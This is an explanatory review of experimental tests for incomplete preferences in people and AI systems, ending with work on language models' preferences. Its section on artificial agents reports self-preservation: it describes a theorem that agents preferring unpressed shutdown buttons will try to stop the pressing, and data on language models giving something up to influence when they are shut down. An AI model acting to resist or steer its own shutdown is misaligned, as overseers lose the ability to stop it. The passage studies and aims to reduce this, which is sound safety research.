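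Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object in *Difficult Decisions* that deferral takes place over time, so it can have explanations other than incomplete preferences. Someone may defer because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep their options open, they would rather randomise, or they hope to learn what they want.

Gerasimou's own check partly supports this objection. When he fitted the models separately to the first and last 25 decisions, only 15 of the 74 well-explained free-choice subjects had the same best model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from an incomplete model to the complete one. Halving the data makes the classification noisier, but some subjects may have formed preferences during the experiment. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found some evidence of such learning in an earlier experiment, among subjects who could not defer. A deferral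 is therefore better evidence that a subject's preferences are incomplete at that moment than that they will stay incomplete.

The test can also miss gaps in preferences, since a person who cannot rank two gift cards may still prefer to choose now. Subjects selected everything on 8.5% of the menus when they had to choose and on 6.9% when they could defer. The difference suggests that some people who would have deferred selected everything when they couldn't, so selecting everything is not a reliable sign of indifference either.

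### Asking for a mixture

Halevy and colleagues avoid delay altogether. Their subjects see two shapes and can bet on which is larger. Both bets pay the same prize, so only beliefs can be unsettled. Each subject answers three questions:

- What known chance of winning the prize is worth as much as the bet on the left shape? The answer can be one number or a range.
- What known chance is worth as much as the bet on the right shape?
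- Which bet would you like, or with what probability would you like each?

To pay the subject for one of the first two questions, the experimenters randomly draw r, a lottery's chance of winning. The subject gets the lottery if r is above the stated range and the bet if r is below it. If r is inside the range, a coin toss decides between them, so a subject who states a range is asking for a coin toss at every r within it.

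A subject who maximises expected utility gives two single numbers that add up to one. A subject who follows the maxmin rule, which values an act by its worst case, also gives two single numbers, but they may add up to less than one. A range fits neither theory, but it doesn't by itself show that the subject's preferences are incomplete, because a person with complete preferences might like to hedge and so strictly prefer the mixture to either of its parts.

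The answers to the two bets together can rule out hedging. Halevy and colleagues use the example of someone who states a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both. At r = 0.54, this person takes an even mixture of the left bet and the lottery when they could have had the lottery itself. If their preferences are complete, the mixture must be at least as good as a known 54% chance of winning. The same holds for the mixture with the right bet. People who like to hedge have convex preferences, which means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of the two is too. An even mixture of the two mixtures must then be at least as good as a 54% chance.

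But half of that combined mixture is an even split between the two bets, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger, so the whole mixture wins with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.54 = 0.52. Nobody who wants to win should consider a 52% chance at least as good as a 54% chance, so complete and convex preferences cannot explain the answers. The answers are consistent with Bewley's preferences, under which taking a mixture shows only that the person did not prefer the lottery.

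Many answers in the experiment fitted expected utility. Those that did not almost always conflicted with the common theories that combine several probability distributions with complete preferences, and often with the much broader class of complete and convex preferences. Many subjects gave such answers in only some rounds. Subjects also tended to take longer on rounds where they stated a range, which is evidence against carelessness.

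This test is the most demanding because it attributes a choice to a gap only if every theory in a broad class rules that choice out. Its scope is narrow because the mechanism needs two complementary bets with the same prize, so it can detect unsettled beliefs but not a gap in preferences between law and poetry. It also gives only a lower bound, since a person with a gap can always answer with a single number.

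In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), as Halevy and colleagues describe it, subjects could mix a bet on an urn of unknown composition with lotteries of various known chances, and then stated how much they would pay to be able to mix. A subject with complete preferences can be indifferent between the bet and at most one of the lotteries. Such a subject who mixes across a whole range of lotteries must strictly prefer mixtures, and so should be willing to pay something for them. Cettolin and Riedl therefore take a willingness to pay of zero as the sign of a gap. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the benefit of hedging may be too small to be worth paying for. A positive amount is less informative, since someone with a gap might pay to avoid the decision.

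Another design lets subjects hand the choice to an algorithm. Halevy and colleagues point out that this design gives subjects no incentive to answer truthfully and doesn't let them instruct the algorithm to randomise, even if they would like that best.

Mixing on its own is weak evidence of a gap in someone's preferences. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations for mixing: convex preferences over risks, incomplete preferences, and choices that simply vary from one occasion to the next. Variable choice accounted for most of the mixing, and the other two explanations accounted for a small proportion of the observations.

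### Choosing from the same menu many times

An observer who cannot offer mixtures can offer the same choice repeatedly and count how often the agent chooses each option. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin whenever its preferences allow either option. Another has complete preferences and regards A and B as equally good, but makes random errors that depend only on the difference in utility between the options.

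| Menu | Gap between A and B | Indifference | Complete preferences with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A half the time | A half the time | A half the time |
| {A+, B} | A+ half the time | always A+ | A+ 60% of the time |
| {A, A+} | always A+ | always A+ | A+ 60% of the time |

Random choice from {A, B} is not enough to identify a gap. The sign of a gap is the combination of the other two rows, where the agent still chooses randomly between A+ and B but always chooses A+ over A. An agent that experiments to find out what the options are like should sometimes choose A even when A+ is available, but less often as it learns.

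The errors in the last column are the simplest kind. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1972 (quoted by Halevy and colleagues) that choice probabilities also reflect "the difficulty of comparing" the options. A+ and A are easy to compare because one is better in both respects, so even an agent with complete preferences might take A+ from {A, A+} almost every time and still choose nearly at random from {A+, B}. Larger improvements to A help to distinguish errors from incomplete preferences. As the improvement grows, the frequency of choosing the improved option over B should rise gradually if the agent is making errors. If it is not, the frequency should stay flat until the improved option is good enough for the agent to prefer it to B. Small differences are hard to detect, however, since it takes nearly 800 independent choices to have an 80% chance of telling a frequency of 55% from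 one of 50% at the usual level of significance. Thick indifference, as in the line-length experiment by Duffy and Smith, can also persist after small improvements.

People can also learn between repetitions. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, ask whether people change their answers because they are learning their preferences or because they are indifferent. In the design described in the related *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced 15 menus five times each and could defer. The first 15 and last 15 decisions used the same menus in the same order. Learning should bring subjects' late choices closer to a strict ranking than their early ones, while indifference should make their choices over all the rounds fit one ranking with ties. A third possibility is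 that their preferences are incomplete, in which case the pooled choices would satisfy Eliaz and Ok's axiom but not the traditional one.

Theories disagree about whether an agent's choices between options it cannot rank look random, and whether the agent wants to randomise. According to Halevy and colleagues, Efe Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid (2022) explicitly assume a relationship between random choice and incomplete preferences. In a recent model by Edi Karni, passing impulses settle the choice, so the agent looks random to an observer but has no wish to randomise. Repeated choices could reveal which options such an agent cannot rank, but offering it the chance to randomise would not. Neither test would reveal incomplete preferences in an agent that follows inertia or always breaks ties in the same way.

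Sometimes an observer sees only one choice from each of many people. If 70% of a large group take A over B, at most 70% strictly prefer A, and if preferences can be incomplete, it could be that nobody does. A second menu can still give evidence of incomplete preferences. Suppose everyone prefers A+ to A, and a similar group chooses between A+ and B. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences who would take A over B must also take A+ over B, so at least 70% should take A+. If only 60% do, at least 10% of people would take A over B and B over A+. Their preferences must be incomplete or intransitive, and the observer can infer this without seeing anyone choose twice. A share of 70% or more would be inconclusive.

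### Artificial agents trained to choose at random

Elliott Thornley's shutdown proposals use the repeated-choice test as a design target. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates the theorem behind them. Suppose an agent satisfies six assumptions about its preferences and planning. If it prefers what it expects to get when its shutdown button is not pressed to what it expects to get when the button is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. Thornley proposes to remove this preference by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

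Thornley infers preferences from behaviour. An agent that reliably chooses X over Y prefers X, and an agent that chooses between them at random lacks a preference. The lack of preference is a gap if it persists after some sweetening of one of the options.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train simple agents to behave in this way as they move around a grid. The more often an agent has already chosen runs of a given length, the smaller its reward for another run of that length. The two measures of success correspond to the two informative rows of the table. An agent is "neutral" if it chooses at random between lengths, and "useful" if it pursues its goal effectively given each length. The agents learned to be both. An earlier version of the paper called the plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

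The criterion is a clear definition that engineers can train for, but as a test it has the weaknesses of repeated choice. An agent that always resolves a gap in its preferences in the same direction counts as having a preference, while errors and exploration count as a lack of one. The training method also complicates the test, because an agent that maximises this reward over a series of runs does best by varying their length. Its random choices could then come from a complete ranking with varied series at the top, which would resemble hedging more than a gap.

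For shutdown, which account is right may matter less than whether the agent will give anything up to change when it stops. The successor paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), tests this. It extends the method to deep reinforcement learning and to language models. The deep reinforcement learning agents were 11% or 18% more useful on the test set than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm. According to the paper's summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the language models were then put in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

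| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it is the likeliest choice | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The second row is encouraging, but the first is a problem for the criterion. A model that pays with probability 0.30 is choosing at random, so by definition it has no preference between paying and not paying. But an agent that lacks preferences only between lengths, and wants to do well whatever the length, should prefer not to pay. At least some of the remaining randomness therefore looks like error.

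Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce agents' performance. The gains in usefulness are evidence against this claim for small environments, where the goals are simple and the designers know how well an agent could perform.

### Can an optimiser register a gap?

Wang rejects randomness as a sign of incommensurable options. In machine learning, entropy measures how evenly an agent's policy spreads probability over the available choices. The split may be even because two options are equally good or because the agent is uncertain which is better, so high entropy does not identify a hard choice. Wang is right about choices from a single menu. Wang also claims that behaviour alone can never clearly separate incommensurability from equality. That is too strong for preferences, since the agent's response to sweetening separates the two if indifference is transitive.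 The claim is more plausible for relations of value, such as parity.

Wang proposes an agent with several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently, so that a choice counts as hard when the models conflict. This builds a multi-utility representation into the agent. An observer with access to the reward models could look for gaps in the agent's preferences directly instead of inferring them from choices. Whether those gaps are meaningful would depend on the range of weights the designers chose. Wang explores the idea conceptually but does not test it.

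### Letting language models decline to choose

Most studies of language models' preferences make the model pick one of two answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two further answers: that the options are equal, and that it depends or the model cannot decide. In one part of the study, they asked which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, covering every ordered pair of 16 values in five wordings. In the other part, they presented 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which different values favoured different actions.

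On the abstract questions, the models gave one of the two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. On the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always gave neutral answers, while the Llama models mostly still chose a side. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the values on the abstract questions with its ranking on the dilemmas, leaving out the neutral answers. When they allowed neutral answers only on the abstract questions, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in both parts, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained.

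The study shows that forced answers hide a great deal, but it doesn't show that they hide gaps in preferences. Someone who could rank every specific case could still sensibly answer "it depends" to a general question about privacy and truthfulness. The model also gives up nothing by answering neutrally, and the study has no sweetened options, which would test whether a slight improvement to one option changes the answer. A model that always answers neutrally resembles the nine human subjects whom Gerasimou excluded. It may have gaps everywhere, or it may just have a habit of giving that answer.

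Forcing a choice can make a language model's preferences look complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds near-perfect completeness for most models when each choice is a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at one step. But when offered two identical portfolios, several of the models favoured one because of its position or label. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B scored almost zero. If a model reliably picks one of two identical portfolios, its completeness means only that it always gives an answer.

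We can check how far to trust the neutral answers by asking about preferences that are known to be incomplete. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models somebody else's partial ranking and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. If no chain of stated preferences connects the two items, the correct answer is that nothing follows. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked unconnected items anyway, for instance by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B instead missed chains that connected two items and declared the items incomparable.

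Adding "not enough information" to the list of answers helped Gemini recognise gaps in a person's preferences, but led Claude to report gaps where there were none. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, and reasoning about another person's preferences is a different task from having preferences. Still, if a model misreports gaps described in its prompt, there is reason to doubt its reports about gaps in its own preferences.

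*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits rankings to models' choices between pairs rather than relying on their reports. It presents each pair in both orders and in several wordings, and finds that a combination of several rankings predicts the choices better than a single one. We would expect this result from a model with unsettled trade-offs, but also from one that makes inconsistent errors. The datasets partly control for this. Two concern taste or morality, such as which joke is funnier, and two concern facts, such as which city has more people. Comparing two populations involves no trade-off, so where several rankings are needed for the cities, the reason must be error or ignorance. Disagreement on the jokes and dilemmas could count as evidence of incomplete preferences only if it exceeds what errors of that kind would produce.
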